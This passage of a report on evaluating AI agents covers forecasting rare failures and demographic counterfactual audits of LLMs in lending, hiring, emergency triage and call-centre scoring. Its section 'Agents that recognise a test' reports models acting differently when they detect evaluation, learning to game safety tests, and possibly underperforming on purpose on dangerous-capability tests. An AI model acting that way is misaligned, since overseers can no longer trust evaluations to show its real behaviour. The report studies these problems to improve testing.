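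The "deployment" queries in these experiments came from the same generator as the test queries, so the experiments did not compare forecasts with failures after a product's release. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real users may change their behaviour in response to the model. The method would also need a lot of computation for agents that take many steps. A tester can sometimes calculate the probability of a short output directly, but measuring a 1 in 10,000 chance of a bad loan decision would take tens of thousands of complete runs on one file.

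Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that random noise in the highest scores usually makes the forecast too high, while a rare type of query missing from the test makes it too low. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 has income in two countries, and a loan agent handles such files badly. A million applications would include about 1,000 of these files, but a test of 300 files has a 74% chance of including none, and no line fitted to the other files would reveal the problem.

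Schwarzer and Niekum then tried the method on toxic prompts from real users. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

Schwarzer and Niekum train the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about three. However, training for accurate forecasts can make a model worse. When a model had to keep a password secret, one version of the training reduced the squared error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest chance of revealing the password from about 11% to over 50%. The versions they recommend include constraints meant to prevent this, but they tested those versions only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

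*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) avoids extrapolation by sampling answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference in how likely each version is to give them. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the original's rate is 1 in 10,000. This takes far fewer samples than testing the original until it fails. But the method estimates the risk for a given query, so a tester still has to know which queries users will send.

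### Agents that recognise a test

A forecast based on tests can also fail because the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, describes a study by the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

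The models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. A forecast based on the test would have predicted too many failures, whereas the usual worry is that tests predict too few. References to being tested appeared in the models' reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and also in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, so some agents mistake real work for a test.

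A model's belief about what the test measured seemed to matter more than whether it recognised a test. The success rate was 61.3% when the model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. A model that suspects a trick might ignore a genuine warning. The comparison does not prove this, because the cases that looked like tricks may have differed in other ways, and the researchers describe the match between test and real cases as approximate.

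According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives the share of audit transcripts in which recognizing a test appeared to influence a concrete choice. A judge model assessed this using readings of the tested model's internal processes. The share was 43%, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's, which count any mention of a test in the model's reasoning.

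In a post, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a user cannot correct a forecast for the effect. With a 43% rate, the audit could have made the model look safer than it is or less safe, or the influences could have mostly cancelled out.

*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the evaluator Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also recognise safety tests. According to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026), Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

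Models may be less likely to recognise more realistic tests, but a newer model may recognise a test that an older one did not. Infobae reports that OpenAI's newer models notice inconsistencies in simulated tool responses, even when the rest of the test comes from real conversations. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The report also says that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, in which case a low score would not show that the model lacked them.

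If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, testing can greatly underestimate how often it will fail in real use. Suppose a loan agent recognises 80% of tests and never fails those, but fails 2% of the time otherwise. It will fail 0.4% of all tests, but 2% of the time in real use if it never mistakes real use for a test. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 0.4% estimate more precise but no closer to 2%.

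The same recognition rate would weaken the evidence from 300 clean runs. If the agent's behaviour in recognised tests doesn't predict its behaviour in real use, only 60 of the runs are informative. Those 60 rule out failure rates above about 5%, rather than 1%, so the agent could still fail nearly 50,000 times in a million runs. This calculation assumes that the testers can identify the 60 runs, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

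## Audits that change one demographic detail

An agent that gets 2% of loan files wrong might make those mistakes evenly across applicants or mostly on one group. The overall failure rate would be the same in both cases, so auditors check for uneven treatment by giving a system several copies of a case that differ only in a demographic cue, usually the person's name.

Economists first used this approach on people. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés that had randomly assigned names. Résumés with typically white names drew about 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. Researchers call this a correspondence audit because the employer sees only the written application.

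Bertrand and Mullainathan could compare only average callback rates, because an employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice. An auditor can submit the same résumé to a language model under both names, resetting the model between requests, and compare the two decisions directly.

### Matched sets and how to score them

A set of copies that differ only in the demographic cue is called a matched set. To audit a loan agent, a tester would:

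1. Collect loan files that contain no hint of the applicant's group.
2. Choose several names that people associate with each group.
3. Make one copy of each file per group, changing only the name and any pronouns.
4. Submit every copy separately, with the same instructions, and compare the decisions.

Suppose a tester does this with 100 files and two groups, X and Y, for three hypothetical agents.

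| | Agent D | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves both copies | 55 | 55 | 15 |
| Approves only the X copy | 14 | 10 | 5 |
| Approves only the Y copy | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Rejects both copies | 25 | 25 | 80 |
| Flip rate | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Approval rate, X and Y | 69% and 61% | 65% and 65% | 20% and 15% |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The flip rate is the share of files whose decision changes when the name changes. It does not show who benefits. For example, agents D and E have the same flip rate, but only D favours X. Some flips would happen even if the name stayed the same, because an agent's decisions vary from run to run.

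The selection-rate ratio is the lower of the two groups' approval rates divided by the higher. Under the "four-fifths rule" in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Agent F has the lowest flip rate but still falls below 0.8, because it approves so few people that five lost approvals make a large proportional difference.

If the agent also gives each applicant a score, the tester can average the score differences between copies. Suppose X scores four points higher than Y on one file and four points lower on the next. The average difference is zero, but the average absolute difference, which ignores the sign, is four. The tester needs both averages, the first to see which group the agent favours and the second to see how much the name affects individual scores.

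When there are more than two groups, *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) averages the flips over every pair of copies. If an agent approves two of three copies of a file, the decisions differ in two of the three pairs, so the file counts as two thirds of a flip.

### What else a name signals

People infer more than race or gender from a name. Morla and colleagues checked how the names in their audit were perceived. The intended race was almost always clear, but perceived social class was closely correlated with it. Names also differ in familiarity. If an agent prefers Emily to Lakisha, the audit shows that the name changed the decision, but not whether race, class or familiarity was responsible.

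An agent that rejects an applicant because of their name may be reacting to the race or the social class that the name suggests. The difference matters to anyone trying to fix the agent or predict whom else it will disadvantage, though it matters little to the rejected applicant. A tester can narrow down the explanation by using many names per group, or by comparing names from different racial groups that suggest a similar social class. Stating the person's race removes the ambiguity, but real loan files rarely do so, and a model might be more likely to recognise the file as a test.

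Audits that change only names can also miss disparities. Real applicants from two groups may differ in their addresses, schools or ways of writing, and an agent that ignores names, and so passes the audit, could still react to those differences.

### Hiring audits that disagree about direction

In early audits, researchers asked language models for a single decision or piece of advice. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) asked Anthropic's Claude 2 to make seventy kinds of decision, such as whether to grant a loan, and varied the person's age, race and gender. Claude 2 tended to favour women and non-white people and to disfavour older people. In *What's in a Name?*, Haim, Salinas and Nyarko (2024) asked for advice involving a named person and found nearly the opposite, with the least favourable advice given when the name was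 a Black woman's.

An and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, but scored Black men lower. An audit that only compared women with men, or Black applicants with white applicants, could have missed the disadvantage for Black men.

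In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied whether instructions can prevent such disparities. In simple hiring tests, telling the model not to discriminate worked well. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, and a requirement to accept only the best candidates. Despite the instructions, interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men.

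One possible reason is that a more selective employer has more borderline candidates. If a model would interview almost everyone, a small preference rarely changes a decision. Whatever the cause, a lender cannot assume that an instruction that worked in a simple test will also work with its full lending policy.

The small hiring effects that Morla and colleagues found also disadvantaged white men. These studies used different models and tasks, so they do not show why the direction of the bias varies. Developers may have trained newer models to avoid the best-known prejudices and overcorrected in some settings. Auditors should test for disparities in both directions, because an audit designed to detect only the pattern Bertrand and Mullainathan found would have missed several of these results.

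### Emergency triage

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) applied the method to emergency departments, where nurses rate how urgently each patient needs care, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The researchers took the symptoms, vital signs and medications of real patients at a Boston hospital and added invented names. They made 9,346 pairs in which only the patient's gender and first name changed, and chose the new name to suit the patient's race. Five models then rated each copy in a single call.

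The study gives each model's flip rate and the ratio of flips in which the woman was rated less urgent to flips in which the man was. The third and fourth columns below combine those two figures. The last column shows the flip rate after Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender from both copies.

| Model | Flip rate | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent | Flip rate, details removed |
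|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 63.5% |

DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent about twice as often as it did the man. Gemini's ratings also favored the man, while Nemotron's slightly favored the woman. For GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral, the difference between the man and the woman could be due to chance.

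Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are systematically sensitive to gender, because every flip rate exceeds the 5% they had allowed in advance for random variation. The last column undermines this conclusion for three of the models. Removing the identifying details makes the two copies identical, so any difference between their ratings must come from run-to-run variation. DeepSeek's ratings differed almost as often on these identical copies as on copies that differed in gender.

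The direction of DeepSeek's flips is therefore the evidence of its bias. Random variation should hurt men and women about equally, and DeepSeek's flips did so when the details were removed. When the copies showed the patient's gender, more than twice as many flips went against women as against men. The imbalance was greatest for chest pain, where 91 flips went against the woman and 10 against the man. A hospital that looked only at flip rates would worry most about Nemotron and might miss DeepSeek's bias.

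Gemini's disparity also depended on age. Its flips went slightly against men among patients under 45, but against women by about two to one among those 65 and over. Young and Matthews contrast this with human care for heart attacks, where the survival disadvantage is greatest for younger women. An auditor who expected a model to copy human prejudices would have looked for the disparity against women in the younger group instead of the older one.

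Another common fairness check would have missed DeepSeek's bias. It compares how often women and men with the same urgency rating are later admitted to hospital, and those shares differed by no more than 1.3 percentage points. The check shows whether a rating means the same thing for both groups, but not whether a woman would have received a more urgent rating if she were a man. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in only about one in 12 pairs, which is probably too few to change the average admission rates much.

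### Separating the name from the gender

Young and Matthews tested the name and the stated gender separately. When they changed only the gender and pronouns, DeepSeek's flips still went against women, by 1.57 to 1, compared with 2.15 to 1 when they changed the name as well. When they replaced one woman's name with another woman's, or one man's with another man's, the flips had no consistent direction. The stated gender seems to account for much of the bias, and a matching name seems to strengthen it.

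The results for Gemini are harder to believe. Changing only the gender or only the name flipped 18% to 19% of its ratings, while changing both flipped 11.7%. Young and Matthews suggest that ratings are more stable when the name fits the stated gender. But the names in the name-only copies also fitted, and those ratings flipped about as often as the ones in the gender-only copies.

A simpler explanation for some of the flips may be that Gemini ran on a different online service for these tests. The researchers appear to have compared its ratings of the altered copies with its original ratings from the first service. DeepSeek ran on the same service throughout.

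Young and Matthews also told the models to ignore demographics. This reduced Gemini's imbalance from 1.34 to 1.10 but left DeepSeek's almost unchanged, at 2.12. The instruction also raised Mistral's flip rate from 12.7% to 34.3% and GPT-4.1-Nano's from 9.9% to 38.1%. It may have drawn these models' attention to gender, as the researchers suggest, or it may have made their ratings less stable. Having the models rate identical copies under the new instruction would have distinguished between these explanations.

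Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised flip rates for four models, and DeepSeek's reached 57.5%. Gemini's rate hardly changed, but only because the model now put 93% of its ratings in the most urgent category.

These results come from short written summaries, but a triage nurse also sees how a patient looks, breathes and moves. A model working with a nurse might do better or worse than it did here.

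Other researchers have used a language model to study human decisions. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) describes a model trained to imitate the triage decisions in French hospital records. When the researchers swapped patients' genders, the model's ratings changed in a consistent pattern, which they also found in the Boston data. They caution that clinicians would need to check the results before anyone draws conclusions about bedside care.

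### Assessing call-centre workers

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues at Observe.AI tested models that assess call-center workers. The models read transcripts and answered questions such as whether the worker had greeted the customer. They also gave a confidence score and wrote feedback for the worker. These assessments can affect pay and promotion.

The researchers tested 18 models on 3,000 real transcripts and varied 13 kinds of detail. Some concerned the worker's identity, such as gender, ethnicity, religion or disability. Others concerned the worker's style, such as politeness, or background information, such as earlier performance scores. When the researchers reworded a transcript, another model checked that its meaning had not changed.

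Average flip rates ranged from 5.4% for the most consistent model to 13.0% for the least. Larger models were generally more consistent, but the most accurate models were not always the fairest. Information about the worker's past performance had the greatest effect, with flip rates of up to 16.4%. Cues in workers' speech also still led to differences, so swapping names alone would have missed part of the problem. Instructions to be fair helped only modestly.

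The researchers counted a flip the same way whichever worker benefited, and they averaged the absolute differences between scores. The results on these two main measures therefore show that irrelevant details can change an assessment, but not which workers lose out.

Some of the details are also more likely than a name to be relevant. An assessor asked whether a worker greeted the customer should ignore last month's scores, but one asked about empathy might reasonably answer differently if the worker says "I see" instead of apologising warmly. For such questions, a changed answer is weaker evidence of unfairness than it would be after a change of name.

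### Personas that change how an agent performs

The hiring, triage and call-centre audits all test how a model judges a finished file in a single call. A loan agent can also treat people differently before it makes a decision, for example by asking applicants from one group for more documents. To test for this, the tester needs a matched set of complete runs in which the agent can call tools, and must record each request as well as the final decision.

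Cao, Sun and Yue (2025), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, tested agents over many steps but attached the demographic cue to the agent itself. Before each task, they told the model to adopt a persona, such as a woman, a Muslim or a farmer, and inserted a scripted reply in which the model agreed. They tried 23 personas with three models on five sets of tasks: household chores in a simulated home, online shopping, a card game, operating a computer and querying a database.

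The persona was irrelevant to all the tasks, but it sometimes changed the results considerably. The largest changes were in the card game, where the scores were as follows.

| Persona | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 71.2 | 61.7 |
| Black | 70.9 | 65.6 | 45.8 |
| White | 66.7 | 77.0 | 37.9 |
| Asian | 67.0 | 47.8 | 57.9 |
| From Africa | 70.6 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
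| From Europe | 70.1 | 58.7 | 52.0 |
| From America | 59.1 | 59.4 | 49.6 |

The paper's headline figure, a fall of "up to 26.2%", comes from DeepSeek-V3, whose score fell from 71.2 to 45.0 when it was told it was from Africa. That is a fall of 26.2 percentage points, or more than a third of its score. The pattern differed between models. DeepSeek-V3 got its highest score when told it was white, while Qwen3 got its lowest.

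GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3 did worse with all six of these personas than with none. Role-play in general may have caused part of the drop, because the runs without a persona also lacked the extra opening exchange. A neutral persona, such as "a person", would have been a better comparison. Comparing the personas with each other avoids this problem, and the 32-point gap between DeepSeek-V3's white and African personas is hard to attribute to role-play alone.

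Cao and colleagues also see stereotypes in the household tasks, where GPT-4o-mini scored 56% with a female persona and 46% with a male one. The evidence for this is thin. The results have no margins of error, and all the household scores in their table of racial and geographic personas are even percentages, which suggests a test of 50 tasks. If so, the gap between the female and male personas is only five tasks. In the shopping and database tasks, no racial or geographic persona changed a score by more than three points.

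Demographic personas are a more realistic risk for a personal assistant that adopts its user's background to act on that person's behalf than for a loan agent, because a lender is unlikely to tell its agent to act as someone from Africa. If the persona makes the assistant less competent, some users get worse service even though the assistant never evaluates them.

### Everyday choices and a crowd of reviewers

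Personas can also change an agent's preferences. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in everyday decisions based on an American survey of how people spend their time. For each racial group, gender identity or political ideology, a language model wrote 20 personas with names, backgrounds and preferences. GPT-5.4 then played each persona in an imagined situation and chose between two reasonable actions, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. Each test was a single choice, with no tools or further steps.

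The researchers collected 506 scenarios in which the groups' choices differed significantly. Only 25% of very conservative personas completed the census online, while every persona from the other political groups did. Every non-binary persona made its own name tag instead of taking a printed one. In nearly half the scenarios, all 20 members of at least one group made the same choice, although the personas were meant to be different people.

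Alexander and colleagues deliberately searched for such differences, so the 506 they found do not indicate how common they are. They tested 804 combinations of an activity and a demographic characteristic. When a scenario showed no significant difference, they wrote a new one, up to three times. With a 5% false-positive rate and four attempts, chance would produce a significant difference for up to 19% of combinations, or about 150, so most of the 506 differences are probably real. When Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max repeated 306 of the scenarios, the groups' choices fell in the same order more than 92% of the time.

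The source of the differences is less clear, because the personas varied in their backgrounds and preferences as well as their demographic labels. If a conservative persona's description mentions a love of paper planners, an agent that chooses paper is only following the description, and the stereotype would lie in how the personas were written. The other models used the same personas, so their agreement does not settle the question. A stricter test would keep each biography fixed and change only the demographic label.

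Auditors who find hundreds of disparities also have to decide which to investigate. Alexander and colleagues collected 8,010 choices from 500 American adults, who saw pairs of cases and picked the one that deserved priority for review. When different people saw the same pair, they chose the same case only 52.9% of the time. But when all the choices were combined, 70 of the 306 cases ranked clearly above or below average in priority, compared with about 17 if people had chosen at random.

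Participants gave priority to decisions with higher stakes and to cases where everyone in a group acted alike. The size of a disparity affected their priorities only in cases about political ideology. They gave the lowest priority to cases about gender identity, even when the split between groups was extreme.

Participants' written explanations suggest that they often judged whether a difference seemed realistic. In one scenario, female personas were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women look frightened, while another thought it was what a woman would do. Some participants flagged cases because they contradicted a stereotype, such as when men called a child's caregiver more often than women did. A company that let a crowd choose which disparities to investigate could therefore overlook those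 that match a familiar stereotype.

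## Telling group disparity from run-to-run noise

In the earlier example, Agent D changed its decision on 20 of 100 loan files when only the name changed, and 14 of those changes favoured group X. This pattern could reflect discrimination or chance. An agent that ignored names but was inconsistent on borderline files could also change 20 decisions, and the split between groups would be at least as uneven as 14 to 6 about 12% of the time. Before concluding that Agent D discriminates, a lender needs to know the noise floor, which is the difference between groups that run-to-run variation alone would produce.

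### The noise floor for yes-or-no decisions

A tester can find the floor for a flip rate by submitting identical copies of each file and counting how often two decisions differ. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues did this with a simulated clinical agent in *Instability Floors* (2026). They ran a model identified as Claude Haiku 4.5 ten times on each of 16 invented patients, without changing the patient's description. Each run took the patient from triage to documentation in five model calls, and the researchers recorded six yes-or-no decisions.

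Two runs disagreed in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled drug, a decision for which the instructions gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither size nor vendor explained how the models ranked. A single allowance for noise, such as the 5% that Young and Matthews set for their triage audit, will therefore be too high for some decisions and too low for others.

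Measuring the floor does not settle whether an agent is fair, however. If an agent approves a file with probability p under an X name and q under a Y name, then

expected flip rate = average of the two groups' floors + (p − q)²

Agent B approves each applicant half the time, so it has a floor of 50% for both groups and a flip rate of 50%. Agent C approves X applicants 70% of the time and Y applicants 50% of the time. Its floors are 42% for X and 50% for Y, which average 46%. The squared gap between the approval rates adds 4 points, so its flip rate is also 50%. A tester who measured C's floor only on Y files would find no excess over it.

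Because the formula squares the gap, a ten-point difference in approval adds only one percentage point to the flip rate. Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that a flip rate within the floor is not evidence of fairness, and that testers should count which group each flip favours. If names have no effect, a flip is equally likely to favour either group. Agent D's split of 14 to 6 is inconclusive by this test, but a split of 140 to 60 over 1,000 files would occur by chance in fewer than one in a million audits.

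This test needs only one run per file and group. With about 100 pairs of files, it would have an 80% chance of distinguishing agent C from agent B. It can miss disparities that cancel out, such as when an agent favours X on car loans and Y on mortgages.

### Why six groups look more unequal than two runs

Scores carry more information than yes-or-no decisions, but they are easy to misread when there are more than two groups. Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an early draft of their paper on AgentFairBench, a benchmark that covers hiring, lending and medical triage. They describe each score as a sum:

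score = overall mean + profile effect + group effect + call-to-call noise

The profile effect reflects how strong the candidate is, and is the same for every copy in a matched set. The audit is meant to find the group effect. If the overall mean is 60, a candidate is 12 points better than average, the group effect is −2, and the noise on one call is +5, the tester sees only the total, 75.

Even with no group effect, noise gives the six copies of a profile different scores. The gap between the highest and lowest scores grows on average as copies are added, because an extra score can widen the gap but can't narrow it. If the noise follows a bell curve, the gap averages 1.13 standard deviations for two scores and 2.53 for six.

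The draft compared the gap across six groups with the difference between two identical runs. Since 2.53 divided by 1.13 is about 2.25, a fair agent would have seemed to vary more than twice as much between groups as between runs. Morla and colleagues got a ratio of about 2.4 in a pilot of 864 decisions. The mismatch between six groups and two runs explains nearly all of that ratio, though they first interpreted it as substantial disparity.

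Flip rates have the same problem if a tester counts a file as flipped whenever any of its copies gets a different decision. When each copy has a probability p of approval, the chance that k copies do not all agree is 1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ. If an agent approves 10% of the time, two copies disagree 18% of the time, but at least two of six copies disagree 47% of the time. The table shows how much the result for several groups exceeds the result for two runs when group membership has no effect.

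| Number of groups | Gap in scores | Any disagreement, 50% approval | Any disagreement, 10% approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 1.91 |
| 6 | 2.25 | 1.94 | 2.60 |
| 10 | 2.73 | 2.00 | 3.62 |

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) had already described a related error in audits that compare a model's performance across groups. Performance measured on a sample is slightly wrong for each group, and these errors add to the measured differences between groups. In the paper's simulations, every measure of spread overestimated the true differences.

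The remedy is to compare the gap between six groups with a noise floor that is also based on six draws. Multiplying the two-run difference by 2.25 would give this floor if the noise followed a bell curve. To avoid that assumption, Morla and colleagues collected the deviations between repeated calls on identical inputs, drew six at random, scaled them to match how noisy each profile was, and took the gap between the highest and lowest. They repeated this many times and used the average gap as the floor. Under the original comparison, 32 of 40 sets of results exceeded the floor. After the correction, 10 did, and several of those came from a model whose outputs varied so little between repeated calls that its floor was close to zero and the ratio of gap to floor meant little.

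### Shuffling the group labels

The size of the gap gives no information about whether the same group keeps coming last. A randomisation test does. Suppose an agent scores two files under names from three groups:

| | X | Y | Z | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File 1 | 70 | 74 | 78 | 8 |
| File 2 | 52 | 55 | 58 | 6 |
| Group average | 61 | 64.5 | 68 | 7 |

The test then has four steps:

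1. Find the gap between the highest and lowest group averages, which is 7 here.
2. Shuffle the group labels within each file. For example, X, Y and Z might now have 74, 78 and 70 in file 1, and 58, 52 and 55 in file 2.
3. Recalculate the group averages. They become 66, 65 and 62.5, so the gap falls to 3.5.
4. Repeat the shuffle thousands of times and find how often the gap is at least as large as the original. This proportion is the p-value.

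If the labels do not matter, every arrangement is equally likely, so the original gap should be typical of the shuffled gaps. In this example, 6 of the 36 possible arrangements give a gap of 7, so the p-value is 1 in 6 and the gap could easily be noise. If five files all ranked the groups in the same order, the p-value would be 1 in 1,296.

The tester must shuffle labels within files, because otherwise differences between strong and weak candidates would hide any group effect. The tester must also measure the gap between group averages rather than the gaps within files. File 1 contains the scores 70 and 78, so its gap is 8 however the labels are arranged. If the test used the gaps within files, every shuffle would give the same result as the original labels, and the p-value would be 1 even for an agent that always put X last.

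### What AgentFairBench found

Morla and colleagues tested Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote profiles of 24 job candidates, 12 loan applicants and 12 patients, and gave each profile six names that signalled a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. They also varied the instructions, asking the model to decide directly, reason first, imagine a debate between two reviewers, or state whether it wanted more information. Another version was as long as the reasoning instruction but didn't ask for reasoning. The results for Haiku and Llama cover all the profiles and instructions, while those for Sonnet and Fable cover only hiring, with two versions of the instructions.

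The researchers collected 7,909 decisions, with two or three repeats of each input, and analysed 34 combinations of model, domain and instructions. At the usual 5% threshold, 34 tests would produce 1.7 false alarms on average, so they adjusted the p-values. The table shows the combinations that stood out on either measure.

| Combination | Gap divided by noise floor (95% interval) | Adjusted p-value |
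|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, hiring, direct | 0.97 (0.86 to 1.09) | 0.003 |
| Llama, hiring, direct | 0.79 (0.70 to 0.88) | 0.005 |
| Fable, hiring, debate | 0.99 (0.88 to 1.15) | 0.011 |
| Sonnet, hiring, debate | 0.90 (0.77 to 1.12) | 0.042 |
| Llama, hiring, reasoning first | 1.89 (1.46 to 3.17) | 0.667 |
| Llama, lending, may want more information | 2.40 (1.22 to 13.83) | 1.000 |

In the four hiring combinations with low p-values, the groups differed consistently, although the gaps within profiles were no wider than noise would produce. The highest and lowest group averages were 1.44 to 2.67 points apart on a 100-point scale, and white men's names had the lowest average each time. The group effects were 0.16 to 0.31 times as large as the noise. By a rough calculation, even the largest would widen the gap within a profile by about 5%, too little to detect with these intervals. Averaging over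 24 profiles and two repeats shrinks the noise nearly sevenfold, so a small but consistent shift can show up in the group averages.

In the two Llama combinations with wide gaps, the groups did not rank in a consistent order. Llama ran at temperature zero and usually gave identical inputs the same score, so small reactions to individual names could exceed its noise floor without favouring any group. Such reactions would show sensitivity to an irrelevant change rather than group disparity. The noise floors may also be wrong, because the noise varied greatly between profiles. Morla and colleagues advise cautious readers to discount both results.

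Elsewhere, the floor may be too high. Eleven combinations, mostly Haiku's, had ratios reliably below 1. This should not happen under the researchers' model of scores, in which noise alone gives an average ratio of 1 and a group effect can only raise it. One possible cause is that some of Haiku's repeats date from June and others from August, when the researchers used different software that did not record the exact model version. Any change between those dates would increase the differences between repeats, but not the differences among six copies scored in the same month. A floor that is too high can hide real disparities, but the randomisation test avoids this risk because it does not use the floor.

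### Whether white men really score lowest

A low p-value is evidence that the groups differ, but not that any particular group is at a disadvantage. Two Haiku combinations narrowly missed significance. White men's names came last in one, and Black men's names came last in the other by 4.54 points, the largest gap in the study.

The best evidence for the direction of the disparity is that it recurred. Morla and colleagues began with 12 job candidates and added 12 more after a reviewer asked for a larger sample. With the results pooled, white men's names came last of the six groups in both sets of 12. The researchers report a p-value of 0.028, or 1 in 36, which is the probability that a group named in advance would come last both times by chance. But they did not name a group in their analysis plan, and the probability that the same group, whichever it was, would come last both times by chance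 is 1 in 6.

Each group also had only five names, so a bias against one or two names could look like a group effect. Human raters found the white men's names harder to pronounce than most, and the hardest name included the surname Schroeder. When the researchers removed everyone with that surname, white men still came last in three of the four combinations.

The number of significant results also depends on how the researchers adjust for multiple tests. They changed their rule after seeing that some results used overlapping data, which reduced the count from six to four. A stricter method leaves three. They reported these alternatives and expect the direction of the disparity to be the finding most likely to fail in a replication. But it agrees with some of the larger hiring audits described earlier, so it is worth testing again.

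### The four-fifths ratio

One of the 34 combinations also failed the four-fifths rule. When Sonnet decided directly on job candidates, it advanced 64.6% of those with Black women's names, the highest rate of any group, and 50.0% of those with white men's names, which gives a ratio of 0.774. A small difference in scores can accompany a large difference in decisions if many candidates are near the cutoff.

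These percentages match 24 and 31 approvals out of 48. With one more approval for white men, the ratio would have been 25/31, or 0.81, and Sonnet would have passed. The four-fifths rule does not account for chance, so it is unreliable in small samples.

An agent might always approve 8 of the 24 candidates, always reject 6, and decide the other 10 by coin toss. If each of six groups has two runs per candidate, the highest group will typically have about 29 approvals and the lowest about 23, a ratio of roughly 0.8 even though the agent treats every group the same. Chance then determines which side of the threshold the agent falls on, so a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to collect more data but does not prove discrimination.

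The rule's official status is also uncertain. It comes from the 1978 US guidelines on employee selection, which a Justice Department opinion declared unconstitutional in June 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has since submitted for final review a regulation that would withdraw the guidelines' interpretive parts. Employers could still face claims over unequal outcomes because the Civil Rights Act itself creates that liability.

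### What a null result can rule out

Most of the 34 combinations showed no significant difference between groups. How reassuring this is depends on the test's statistical power, the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size. Morla and colleagues estimated the power by simulating an agent that gives one group lower scores than the other five. The table gives this penalty in standard deviations of the noise.

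| Profiles | Repeats | Calls per group | Power, penalty of 0.8 | Power, penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 24 | 77% | 33% |
| 12 | 3 | 36 | 92% | 48% |
| 24 | 2 | 48 | 98% | 66% |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | over 98% | 97% |
| 36 | 3 | 108 | over 98% | 97% |

Haiku's lending results mostly come from 12 profiles with three repeats. They are good evidence against a large penalty, but the test would miss a moderate one about half the time.

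A noisy agent can pass an audit that a steadier agent with the same bias would fail. Judging from the gaps in their scores, the noise in direct hiring decisions had a standard deviation of about 2.3 points for Sonnet and 4.6 for Haiku. A two-point penalty against one group would be nearly 0.9 standard deviations for Sonnet, which a test with 24 profiles and two repeats would almost always detect. For Haiku, the same penalty would be only about 0.4 standard deviations, and the test might well miss it.

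More calls do not help detect a disparity if a model makes the same decision in nearly every case. Haiku approved 93.8% of the loan applications written to be borderline, so changing the name could rarely turn a rejection into an approval. Llama approved 56% of the same applications, so its lack of a significant disparity is more informative. The triage decisions are weaker evidence for both models. A clinician who reviewed the profiles objected that triage ranks cases by priority, whereas the benchmark required a yes-or-no decision on whether to escalate.

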